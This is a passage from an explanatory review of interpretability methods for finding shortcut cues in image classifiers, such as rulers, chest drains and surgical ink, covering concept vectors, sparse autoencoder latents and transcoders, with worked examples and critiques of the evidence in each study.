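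These results fit the idea that networks spread a cue over several units, though a classifier with hundreds of weights would probably beat a single unit anyway. Some of the highest-ranked images without a "ruler" or "pacemaker" label also turned out to contain a ruler or pacemaker that earlier annotators had missed.

CAVs also helped to repair some of the networks. One method trains a network further with a penalty on the gradient of the class score along the CAV, so that a step towards the cue no longer changes the prediction. For the ResNet50, this raised accuracy on images with the black circle from 28% to 76%. For the vision transformer, the penalty reduced the measured sensitivity to zero on all three image datasets, but accuracy on images with the black circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The network still relied on the circle in a way the CAV did not capture, so a sensitivity of zero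 is weak evidence that a network ignores a cue.

### Naming units with a vision-language model

Looking through hundreds of units by hand is slow. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced, automates the naming with a vision-language model that places pictures and text in a shared space:

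1. Collect a unit's top-activating images and crop each to the part that matters for the unit.
2. Convert the crops into vectors with the vision-language model, and average them.
3. Convert a list of written concepts, such as "ruler visible", into vectors with the same model.
4. Give the unit the concept whose vector is most similar to its own, or no name if the match is too weak.

The method scores each candidate label by taking the unit's similarity to the label and subtracting its similarity to an empty text. If a unit has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler visible", 0.24 to "regular border" and 0.22 to the empty text, the scores are 0.09 and 0.02, and the unit gets the ruler label. Concept relevance propagation then shows how much each unit contributes to a prediction.

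Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG16 that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. Their valid concepts followed the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Their spurious concepts were problems that previous studies had reported, including hair, plasters, red skin, rulers and ink. They found units for a measuring scale, a blue plaster and red skin. Plasters and red skin were highly relevant to the "other" class, and the scale was slightly more relevant to melanoma.

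This audit is a quick way to check a network for known problems, but it could only identify spurious cues on its list. A person can look for others by inspecting the units that match nothing on either list. When Dreyer and colleagues did this for the ImageNet class "ox", some of these units responded to palm trees and watermarks. They report no comparable finding for melanoma.

They also tested how much the network relied on spurious cues by pasting rulers and plasters from real images onto clean ones, and by laying a reddish tint over whole images. Switching off the 40 of the layer's 512 units that were labelled with spurious concepts made the network only slightly less sensitive to these changes. Retraining it on images with randomly added artefacts reduced its sensitivity much more. The 40 units evidently carried only part of the network's response to the cues, so a list of labelled units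 can understate how much a network relies on a cue.

The tint is a less convincing test than the pasted objects. It lowered the switched-off network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. But red skin had counted towards "other" in the audit, so a reddish tint should have helped the network classify these lesions. The tint also recolours the lesion itself, and colour is a valid sign of melanoma, so the drop may come from a change to a core feature.

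### Ranking 20,000 words

Visual concept ranking uses a far longer list. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested the 20,000 most common English words along with terms from dermatology. A vision-language model scores how well each word fits each image, which replaces the hand-picked examples in TCAV. For each word, a linear regression finds the direction v in the multimodal model's activations that best predicts these scores. The word's importance is the average sensitivity over N images:

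importance = (1/N) Σ ∇S(a_i) · v

Here a_i is the activation for image i, and S is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant", averaged over the word's tokens. Unlike a TCAV score, the average of the sensitivities takes their sizes into account. The significance threshold is also strict enough for a long list of words, since 5% divided by 20,000 words is 0.00025%. However, as with TCAV, a tiny but consistent effect can pass the test with enough runs.

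Janizek and colleagues first checked the method on artificial shapes, where they could measure the true effect of each feature. The importance scores tracked the effects well for six of eight pairs of features, such as red and green or squares and circles, but failed for left and right and for top and bottom. In another test, a feature went with one answer in the training images and the opposite answer in the audit images. The method identified the direction of that feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates features with the model's answers.

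They then examined how OpenFlamingo, an open model from 2023, classifies skin lesions. "Tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) were among the words that most raised the probability of "malignant". The images that scored highest for these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. They confirmed the effect by adding such marks to computer-generated pictures of skin. The marks raised the probability for darker skin whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but for lighter skin only when it included none.

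Researchers already knew that skin-cancer networks can rely on ink, but not that this reliance can depend on the prompt and on the patient's skin type. The name "tattoo" was wrong, but it led to surgical ink because the two look alike. A long list of concept names can therefore lead to a cue that is not on it, provided that a person looks at the images and not just the label.

"Wiring" was one of the top concepts for telling normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The highest-scoring images showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. The evidence is the ranking and the example images, with no edit like the one for ink. Pacemakers were also a known cue in this dataset.

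### Drains and scanners in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports. They left its image network unchanged, attached 17 linear classifiers, called probes, at different depths, and trained each to predict a disease from the activations at that point. They then compared the probes' confidence, measured by how far the predicted probability was from 0.5, between groups of patients.

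For collapsed lungs, one suspected cue was the chest drain. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with a drain and 0.812 on those without. An earlier study of another network had reported a larger gap, with AUCs of 0.940 and 0.770. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the later probes were more confident when a drain was present. Pedersen and colleagues consider this a sign of a shortcut, because cues confined to one place had affected the later layers in previous experiments.

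The pattern is weak evidence, however. Confidence also rose in the later layers for patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain, so the rise may partly reflect the disease itself. Patients with drains may also differ in other ways, and the study did not add drains to the images or remove them.

The evidence on scanners is weaker still. Confidence rose early in the network, as it had in previous experiments with noise spread across the image. But the test set had only four collapsed lungs from one of the two makes of scanner, and that scanner's images also had an "R" marker in the corner. For enlarged hearts, which had many more cases, there was no clear difference between the two makes.

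Even a cue as familiar as the chest drain is hard to study without reliable labels. Another network had produced the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of these patients' X-rays and found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none.

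## Audits with sparse autoencoder latents

Since 2025, several groups have audited vision models using sparse autoencoder latents, which are directions in a learned dictionary, instead of single units. Auditors score a latent's contribution to a prediction almost exactly as they scored a unit's in older audits.

### The same formula with new candidates

Suppose a classifier computes a class score y from its last activation x with a linear output layer, y = w · x + c, where w contains the output weights and c is a constant. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as

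x = Σ a_j v_j + b + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. Putting this into the class score gives

y = Σ a_j (w · v_j) + w · b + w · ε + c

The score therefore changes at the rate ∂y/∂a_j = w · v_j as latent j gets stronger. The usual attribution multiplies this rate by the latent's strength:

R_j = a_j × ∂y/∂a_j = a_j (w · v_j)

Because w · v_j is the same for every image, the average over a class is

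mean R_j = (mean a_j) × (w · v_j)

Salient ImageNet ranked units by mean activation times output weight. If v_j points along a single unit, w · v_j is that unit's output weight, so the two formulas are identical.

The latent version therefore has the same problem with rare cues. If a bird feeder appears in few hummingbird pictures, its latent would get a low average attribution, just as the feeder unit did.

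Directions avoid one error that single units cause. In the earlier plaster example, one unit looked relevant although a second unit cancelled its effect on the class score. Both units had an output weight of 1, so a latent that combines both changes, with the direction (0.71, −0.71), would get an attribution of w · v_j = 0.71 − 0.71 = 0. Principal components have the same advantage, but a sparse dictionary provides many more candidates. A layer with 2,048 units has at most 2,048 principal components, while its dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents.

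### Attribution in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues, in *From What to How*, trained a dictionary of 30,000 latents for each of four CLIP image encoders of different sizes. CLIP has no output layer with a weight for each class. It turns a picture and a text into vectors and scores the match by their cosine similarity, so the attribution needs an extra term:

R_j ≈ a_j g_j [cos(v_j, t) − y cos(v_j, x)]

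Here t is the text's vector, x is the picture's vector, y is the current score, and g_j is a positive scaling factor. v_j and x are taken after CLIP's final processing steps, and the formula assumes a bias term in those steps is small.

The first term, called the Logit Lens score, measures how closely the latent's direction matches the text. The second corrects for cosine similarity ignoring length. Strengthening a latent that points the same way as the picture's vector mostly makes that vector longer, which doesn't raise its similarity to the text. Suppose the picture's current similarity to the text is 0.25, and a latent has a cosine of 0.15 with the text and 0.8 with the picture. The bracket is 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05, so strengthening this latent slightly lowers the similarity, even though the latent points towards the text.

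With a linear output layer, R_j exactly equals the drop in the score when the latent is set to zero. In CLIP it is only an estimate, so Dreyer and colleagues tested it. For 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, they switched off the ten most relevant latents one by one and measured the area under the resulting score curve. A smaller area means a better ranking. In the second-largest encoder, the area was about 17 with their attribution and above 25 when they switched off active latents at random.

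Multiplying a latent's strength by its Logit Lens score, without the correction, worked about as well in this test. That product is the closest equivalent of the Salient ImageNet score. The correction helped more in a second test, which started with every latent off and restored the most relevant ones first. Both tests show that the attribution identifies latents that matter to CLIP's score, but not what those latents stand for.

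### Latents that match no expected label

Dreyer and colleagues named the latents with the SemanticLens procedure, using a smaller CLIP model and the class names of ImageNet-21k.

In the second-largest encoder, 17,455 of the 30,000 latents were active on at least 20 images, but for most of these, the top-activating images had little in common visually. Latents with stronger activations tended to have more similar top-activating images (a correlation of 0.75), so a latent that represents a faint cue is likely to be hard to interpret.

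The latents received 5,363 different names, compared with fewer than 500 for principal components. This is good evidence that the dictionary covers more concepts, but the comparison favors the latents, because the layer has only about a thousand principal components and they could not have received 5,363 names.

The next step is to look for latents that are highly relevant to a prediction but agree poorly with every expected label. In practice, Dreyer and colleagues filtered by activation instead of relevance. They kept latents whose activation averaged above 3.0 on their top 20 images, then looked through those that matched the class names poorly. They found latents for clip art, video-game renderings, maps of US states, captions, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0".

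This search doesn't require a list of suspected cues, but its results depend on which cues are listed as expected. Clip art counts as unexpected here because no class name describes it well. The search also shows only what CLIP encodes. In the deletion test, some of the most active latents in the two largest encoders contributed nothing to the score or lowered it, so strong activation doesn't reliably indicate relevance.

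### Latents with more relevance than usual

A second search looks for latents that contribute much more to a class score than they normally do for that class. For each latent and class, Dreyer and colleagues computed the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of the relevance over ImageNet pictures of the class. They then took pictures of other things that CLIP nevertheless matched well with the class name, and computed

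z = (R_j − μ_j) / σ_j

They flagged latents with a z above 3 and inspected them by hand.

Suppose a latent for building sites has a mean relevance of 0.001 on pictures of cranes (the bird), with a standard deviation of 0.002. If its relevance is 0.021 on a picture of a construction crane, z is 10 and the rule flags it. But suppose a graffiti latent has a mean relevance of 0.02 on pictures of freight cars, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If its relevance is 0.03 on a picture of a graffitied wall with no train, z is only 1. The rule therefore tends to miss the most common cues in a class.

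The search, run on one of the smaller encoders, led to 232 failure cases of four types. For each case, the researchers measured how well CLIP ranked true pictures of the class above the misleading ones. The last column shows how much this AUC changed when they used a longer class description and phrases such as "an image of a":

| Type of failure | Cases | Change in AUC with better prompts |
|---|---|---|
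| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the picture | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cue | 57 | −0.005 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the wording of the labels. For example, a construction crane is a crane, so matching it with that word is not a shortcut. Better wording left the spurious cues unchanged, so they are a different kind of problem.

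Dreyer and colleagues don't make clear how many of the 57 visual cues are new. They added 50 known shortcuts from Neuhaus and colleagues to their test pictures, and the 57 may include these 50. If so, the latents led to only seven others.

The misleading pictures are evidence that CLIP's errors affect real photographs. But as with Spurious ImageNet, each photograph contains more than the cue, and the researchers picked photographs that CLIP already scored highly. They also found that the spurious cues misled linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors more easily than they misled CLIP's own text matching. This is plausible because such a classifier can learn coincidences in ImageNet that a text prompt doesn't contain.

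### Red skin around a mole

Dreyer and colleagues also applied their method to WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images. They trained a linear classifier on its image vectors to separate 3,629 melanoma images from 4,000 images of other lesions. Two of the most relevant latents for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink skin in the background and contributed an average of 4.9% and 2.8% of the output.

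To test whether the classifier relied on redness, the researchers doubled the red channel of the test images, capping values at the maximum. Accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Both changes fit the latents' attribution, since extra redness pushed predictions towards "not melanoma". This result is more convincing than that of the red tint in the SemanticLens audit, which lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma when it should have raised it. However, the edit also reddens the mole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the surrounding skin.

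The researchers also used the latent to repair the classifier. They averaged the image vectors of non-melanoma lesions that activated it strongly, subtracted the average for those that activated it weakly, and used the difference as a "redness" direction. They then retrained the classifier on vectors shifted by random amounts along this direction. After retraining, extra redness lowered accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

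SemanticLens had already listed red skin as a spurious concept, based on earlier studies. Finding it through the latents without such a list is a modest success for the method, but the researchers already knew the cue and could easily recognise it.

### ConceptScope and the contents of a dataset

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use latents to audit a dataset instead of a classifier. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for small patches of ImageNet pictures, so each latent also has a rough map of where it is active. GPT-4o writes a short description of each latent for human readers. The method then sorts the latents for each class into three groups:

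- Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, such as a sea turtle's shell.
- Context concepts occur with the class but are not needed to recognise it, such as a forest.
- Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class, such as a beach.

The sorting uses CLIP's similarity P between a picture and the class name. For each latent, Choi and Lim hide the region where it is active, then hide everything else, and average two ratios over the pictures of the class:

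necessity = P(full picture) / P(region hidden)

sufficiency = P(region only) / P(full picture)

A latent's alignment score is the mean of its necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a turtle picture has a similarity of 0.30. If the similarity falls to 0.20 without the shell and is 0.27 for the shell alone, the shell's necessity is 1.5, its sufficiency is 0.9, and its alignment score is 1.2. If the similarity is 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 for the beach alone, the beach's alignment score is about 0.82. Latents with scores far enough above the class average count as target concepts. Any other latent is a bias concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for these remaining latents.

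This procedure can miss the worst shortcuts, because it uses CLIP to measure what is needed to recognise a class. If CLIP relied heavily on graffiti to recognise freight cars, graffiti would have high necessity and sufficiency, and would count as a target concept. A cue that covers the whole picture, such as blur, could also look like a target concept, because hiding the blur latent's region could hide the object too, and keeping only that region would keep the entire picture.

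Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases, where each class has its own spurious attribute, such as a background. For each bias it finds, ConceptScope retrieves ten test pictures, and its score is the share that contain the right attribute. On Waterbirds and CelebA it scored 100%, as did two of the three older methods. On NICO++, a harder benchmark, it scored 73% to 74%, compared with 60% to 67% for the best older method. The older methods look for groups of pictures on which a trained classifier fails. ConceptScope doesn't need a classifier trained on the dataset, so it can find a bias in the training data even if the test set has no pictures that would expose it.

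A separate test measured how well single latents detect annotated attributes such as textures, emotions and actions. Latents had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the better of two methods that search written captions. The latents had an advantage, because Choi and Lim used labelled examples to choose the best latent and threshold for each attribute.

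In datasets without bias labels, Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle pictures show a beach, and only 15% are underwater. The bridegroom class is linked to East Asian settings, necklaces appear with mannequins, and ice rinks in SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, are linked to New York City. Choi and Lim describe these biases as previously unrecognised. They are good candidates for shortcuts. Few people would have thought to include New York in a list of concepts to test for ice rinks.

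But a pattern can exist in the data without a classifier using it. Choi and Lim come closest to testing whether classifiers use such patterns. They split the ImageNet test pictures into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual for the class, and measured the accuracy of 34 pretrained classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, then when only the target was strong, then when only the bias was strong, and lowest when both were weak.

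This order is consistent with classifiers using the bias concepts but depending more on the target concepts, but it is weak evidence that they use any particular cue. An underwater turtle may be harder to recognise because the water is murky or because the turtle is at an unusual angle. Pasting the same turtle onto a beach and into the sea would separate these explanations.

### Seven known shortcuts in a vision transformer

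*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces predictions back through latents in every layer. A vision transformer keeps a running vector for each patch of the picture, and every layer adds to it. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors at each layer. They then estimated how much a latent u in one layer affects the class score m through a latent d in the next:

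importance = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. This is again activation times gradient, except that the comparison is with a typical activation instead of zero. Starting from the most important latents in the last layer, the method repeatedly selects those in the layer before that contribute most to them. The result is a small graph, called a circuit, that shows how the network builds up a prediction.

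In the circuit for a picture of a freight car, a "freight car" latent in a late layer gets its input from latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. A circuit can therefore show a shortcut alongside the core features it competes with, whereas a ranked list of latents doesn't.

The researchers looked for shortcuts in only seven classes. All seven had cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported:

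- Hummingbird: bird feeder
- Freight car: graffiti
- Koala: eucalyptus
- Fireboat: water jet
- Hard disc: label
- Gondola: houses and river
- Racket: tennis court and player

For each class, they took one picture that contained the spurious cue, computed a circuit with three latents per layer, and picked out the spurious latent by hand. They then switched off that latent and tested the network on real photographs. The mean AUC for separating pictures of the object from pictures with only the cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, the repair method by Neuhaus and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.917, but it analyses all the training pictures of a class rather than one.

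Removing one latent per class fixed much of the problem on photographs the researchers had not used to choose it, which is strong evidence that these latents carry the shortcuts. The result also shows that a latent chosen from a single picture can represent a cue across a whole class. However, the study doesn't test whether the method can find unknown shortcuts, because the researchers already knew which classes had a shortcut, what the cue was, and which picture to start from. Someone auditing an unfamiliar class would have to decide which of several latents is spurious, and might start with a picture that lacks the cue.

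### An automatic rule for spurious concepts

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate the choice. They use cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation from a few latents. A transcoder uses latents to imitate a computation, in this case the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer. Latents in one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers:

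output of layer l ≈ Σ W(k→l) z(k), for all layers k up to l

Here z(k) contains the latents of layer k, and W(k→l) is a fixed table of weights. Because these weights are the same for every picture, multiplying one latent's output weights by another's input weights shows how strongly the first can affect the second in general. The researchers also weight each connection by how often the two latents are active together, since two latents that are never active together can have a large but meaningless connection.

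To find shortcuts, they take a latent with a strong effect on a class, such as "freight car", and examine the earlier latents that feed into it. They call a strongly connected earlier latent spurious if it is seldom active in pictures of the class, and causal if it is often active. To make the counts less dependent on ImageNet, they include pictures from two other datasets.

Chen and colleagues give two examples from an ImageNet classifier, graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", and note that both match earlier findings. Both are also among the seven shortcuts in the previous study. They describe their work as the first to aim to uncover spurious correlations without domain knowledge. Spectral relevance analysis didn't need a list of cues either, but a person had to judge the clusters, so the new part is the automatic sorting.

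The sorting rule is questionable because it equates "rare" with "spurious". Water is a common background in pictures of drakes, so the rule would classify it as causal. Spread wings are a core feature of a bird, but they may appear in few pictures of its species, so the rule could classify them as spurious. Two correct examples are too few to show how often such mistakes happen.

Chen and colleagues checked that strong connections matter in general. Replacing the ten most important latents for a class with their average values lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 70% to 44%, averaged over 50 classes, while replacing random latents lowered it to 66%. They did not test whether changing the graffiti or the feeder changes the prediction.

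They also tested a repair on Waterbirds, where most waterbirds in the training pictures are on water and most landbirds are on land. They found the important latents for pictures with each background, and treated those important for only one background as background cues. Replacing these latents with their averages raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, and lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with two kinds of sparse autoencoder reached only 53% and 56% on waterbirds on land. These changes show that the classifier relies on the removed latents, but the researchers already knew that the background was a cue and had to sort the training pictures by it first.

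### A language model judges chest X-rays

In the studies so far, a person or a fixed rule decided which latents were spurious. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, to decide instead. They used chest X-rays, where chest drains are a familiar shortcut for identifying collapsed lungs.

The shortcut was as strong as possible in the training set, where 576 patients had both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 had neither. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of an existing X-ray model, which they left unchanged. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and kept the 120 latents that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.

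For each of these latents, the language model saw the five training X-rays on which it was most active, with the active regions highlighted. It described the highlighted structure in a short phrase and scored it from 0 to 10. It did not see any drain labels, or whether the latent went with or against the diagnosis. The researchers tried two prompts:

| | Tube prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
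| What it says about drains | Every collapsed lung in the training data has a chest drain | Nothing |
| Spurious cues it mentions | Drains, catheters, wires, ECG electrodes, image borders, text and others | Medical devices, image borders, text, patient positioning and other findings that tend to occur together |
| Latents selected | 24 scored 8 or more as a tube or drain | 38 scored 8 or more as spurious |

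The selections shared 18 latents. With the general prompt, the model picked latents for drains but also for ECG electrodes, text printed on the X-ray, and the black strip at the edge of the image.

The researchers used each selection to estimate the directions in which activations change when these cues are present. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for using those directions. They measured success by accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by whether a collapsed lung is present and whether a drain is present. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated reached 56.0%. With either selection, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

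The gain is good evidence that the original classifier relied on something along these directions. It doesn't show how much each cue contributed, because the penalty covered several at once. The directions included nearly all of the drain direction that the researchers had computed separately from labels, so drains probably account for much of the gain. Small differences above 56.0% mean little, since each test group had only 25 patients and one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points.

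The tube prompt can't test discovery, because it contains the answer. The general prompt is a better test, but it still includes an instruction to look for shortcuts, with medical devices as an example. Drains are also a textbook example of a shortcut, so the language model had probably read about them. A drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the training set, so drain latents were almost certain to be among the 120 candidates. Latents for a cue present in 5% of the patients might not have been included.

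The procedure also relied on drain labels, although the prompts contained no labels. Fel and colleagues estimated the directions from 600 further X-rays, selected so that drains were equally common with and without a collapsed lung. They also chose the penalty's settings by accuracy on the worst group, which requires drain labels for the validation patients. Someone who didn't know about the drains could have used the language model's scores, but couldn't have carried out these two steps.

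### Who proposed, identified and tested each cue

In a smaller study, *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) found a latent for hands in an object detection model without having looked for one in advance. The latent was often active when the model reported a knife or a phone, even in some pictures where the object was missing or unclear. They suggest that the model uses the hand as a shortcut, but they did not test this by removing the hand or switching off the latent.

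The studies divide the work between latents, people and other models in different ways:

| Study and cue | Proposed by | Identified by | Test of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyer and colleagues, 57 visual cues in CLIP | Latents with unusually high relevance | Researchers | Photographs with the cue but not the object |
| Dreyer and colleagues, red skin | Latents with high relevance | A second CLIP model and researchers | Recoloured images |
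| Choi and Lim, patterns in datasets | Latents common in a class, with CLIP judging which are needed | GPT-4o | Only a comparison of existing pictures |
| Residual replacement model, seven ImageNet cues | An earlier study | Researchers, from the latents in a circuit | Switching off the latent |
| Chen and colleagues, graffiti and bird feeder | Transcoder latents and an automatic rule | Researchers | None for these cues |
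| Fel and colleagues, drains and other X-ray cues | Latents linked to the diagnosis | A language model | Retraining with a penalty |
| Nandigramwar and colleagues, hands | Latents | Researchers | None |

The evidence that classifiers rely on a cue is strongest for red skin, the seven ImageNet cues and chest drains, all of which were known beforehand. There is no comparable test of the patterns that Choi and Lim report as new, although one would be easy to run. For example, a researcher could replace the New York skyline behind an ice rink with another city's and check whether a scene classifier's score for "ice rink" falls.

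## Tests of whether latents find more than earlier methods

The audits with latents mostly found shortcut cues that people already knew about, so the claim that latents find what older methods miss needs other support. Peng and colleagues make the strongest general case for it. They argue that latents are good at discovering unknown concepts, even though they do worse than simple methods on known ones. The evidence that they do worse on known concepts comes from text. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on latents did no better than classifiers trained on a language model's ordinary activations. In another evaluation, four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than latents did.

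They argue that discovery is different because an ordinary classifier can only be used to test concepts that someone has already listed. A dictionary supplies a list short enough to search.

Their main example is a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on text, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and has a language model describe them. More of its hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, and raters found them more helpful. One of the other methods skipped the sparse autoencoder and selected single dimensions of the text vectors. That comparison is their most relevant evidence because it is the text equivalent of comparing latents with single units.

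None of the evidence from Peng and colleagues concerns images. Their other examples come from language models and from models of biological sequences such as proteins. They mention the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues as a case of a network using illegitimate features, but they only propose that latents could find such features in text.

Latents can help find spurious features even if they are unreliable detectors, because once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that misses half the hospital tags in a dataset could still lead someone to the tag. But they would have to recognise the tag from the latent's example images, which is harder if the latent also responds to something else.

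### Latents and labelled parts of birds

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how well latents match things that people label in images. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on image vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels.

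Each label was matched with a set of up to three latents and counted as present if any of them was active. The match was scored by F1. Suppose 100 pictures show a striped breast, and one latent is active in 50 of them and nowhere else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If a second latent is active in 30 of the other 50 and in 10 pictures without a striped breast, the F1 of the pair is 0.84.

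On CUB, every type of sparse autoencoder scored well below a linear classifier trained on the labels. TCAV gets its concept directions from the same kind of classifier, so someone who has labelled examples of a cue is probably better off using them than searching for a latent. The latents matched the labels better on COCO, where the labels are fewer and more distinct.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a latent in a basic sparse autoencoder can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the images with the concept from those without it. A linear classifier has the same limit, so the gap on CUB does not come from the shape of the regions that latents can pick out. The two differ in training, which places the classifier's boundary to fit the label and the latent's boundary to reduce the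 reconstruction error.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. They used an image-editing model to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differ in one kind of object. For example, if removing cars switches the "car" latents off in 60 of 100 pairs and on in 5, the score is 0.60 minus 0.05, or 0.55.

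Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. With top-k autoencoders on CLIP's bird vectors, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2. More latents are therefore not an advantage in themselves, although the 30,000-latent dictionaries that Dreyer and colleagues used are far larger than those tested.

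Rare features were also a problem. Few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four top-activating images for that attribute showed it. A cue that occurs in only a few images of a class could be missed in the same way.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives latents no credit for concepts missing from the labels. They suspect that some unmatched latents represent backgrounds, where many shortcut cues appear. The study also doesn't compare latents with single units or principal components, so it can't show whether latents improve on them.

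### How to score a whole picture

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested latents alongside concept directions learned from labelled examples and from clusters. Since a vision transformer has a separate activation for each patch, a user has to combine the patches to decide whether a concept is present. With linear classifiers in a version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images, the F1 scores were:

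| Dataset | Average over patches | Summary vector for the picture | Asking the model | Strongest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Most patches inside a concept's region are poor evidence that the concept is present. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the patches inside a labelled region of OpenSurfaces scored higher than 98% of the patches from pictures without the concept. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of patches inside the concept passed.

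Goldberg and colleagues report that detection with latents "remains competitive" but hardly depends on the threshold, probably because training already makes latents sparse. This result is not evidence that latents detect labelled concepts better than directions learned from examples.

The table also shows that a comparison could mislead if it scores the methods differently. On COCO, switching from the average to the strongest patch raised F1 by 0.16, so a latent scored by its strongest patch could beat a CAV scored by its average because of the scoring rather than the dictionary. The choice matters most for small cues. If a tag covers 2 of 256 patches, and those two score 10 while the rest score 0, the average is only 0.08.

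### A tench and an angler in one latent

Shortcut cues are particularly difficult for sparse autoencoders because these cues tend to occur with their class. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that correlated features can merge into one latent when a dictionary is too small to hold both.

The simplest case has two features and one latent. Suppose the features are a tench and an angler who appears only in pictures with a tench. Of all pictures, 30% show a tench alone, 10% show both and 60% show neither. The tench adds (1, 0) to the activation and the angler adds (0, 1). The latent has the direction v = (cos θ, sin θ) and reconstructs an activation x as (v · x)v. Its average squared error is

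error = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents only the tench (θ = 0) has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when θ is about 17 degrees and v is roughly (0.96, 0.29). Training therefore favours a latent that mixes some angler into the tench. Chanin and colleagues found that a penalty on active latents doesn't help here, because the mixed latent is active in exactly the same pictures as a pure one.

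This would mislead an auditor. The latent's strength is 1.25 in pictures with an angler and 0.96 in pictures without one, so the top-activating images all show anglers. Even if the classifier ignores the angler, with output weights of (1, 0), the latent's attribution rises from 0.92 to 1.19 when an angler is present, so the angler seems to support the class.

Older methods can produce the same error. The best direction in this example is also the first principal component when computed without subtracting the average activation. Sparse autoencoders can improve on it only when the dictionary can hold more latents. In the toy experiments, an autoencoder with a dictionary large enough for both features learned them separately if each sometimes occurred without the other.

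If the angler never appears without a tench, a larger dictionary can produce a different distortion, called absorption. The tench latent stops activating whenever an angler is present, and a second latent, whose direction combines tench and angler, activates instead. This is still useful to an auditor because the second latent's images would draw attention to the angler.

Chanin and colleagues also measured merging in two language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and checking how far the old directions shifted along the new ones. Merging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred with 65,536. They did not study image models.

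The closest evidence from images is an example in the study by Klotz and colleagues. The four top-activating images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" in one dictionary were all related to tennis, and one of them showed no ball. The latent seems to represent tennis scenes in general. If so, someone using it to test whether a classifier relies on the ball could mistake the effect of the court or the racket for that of the ball.

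### Too few active latents

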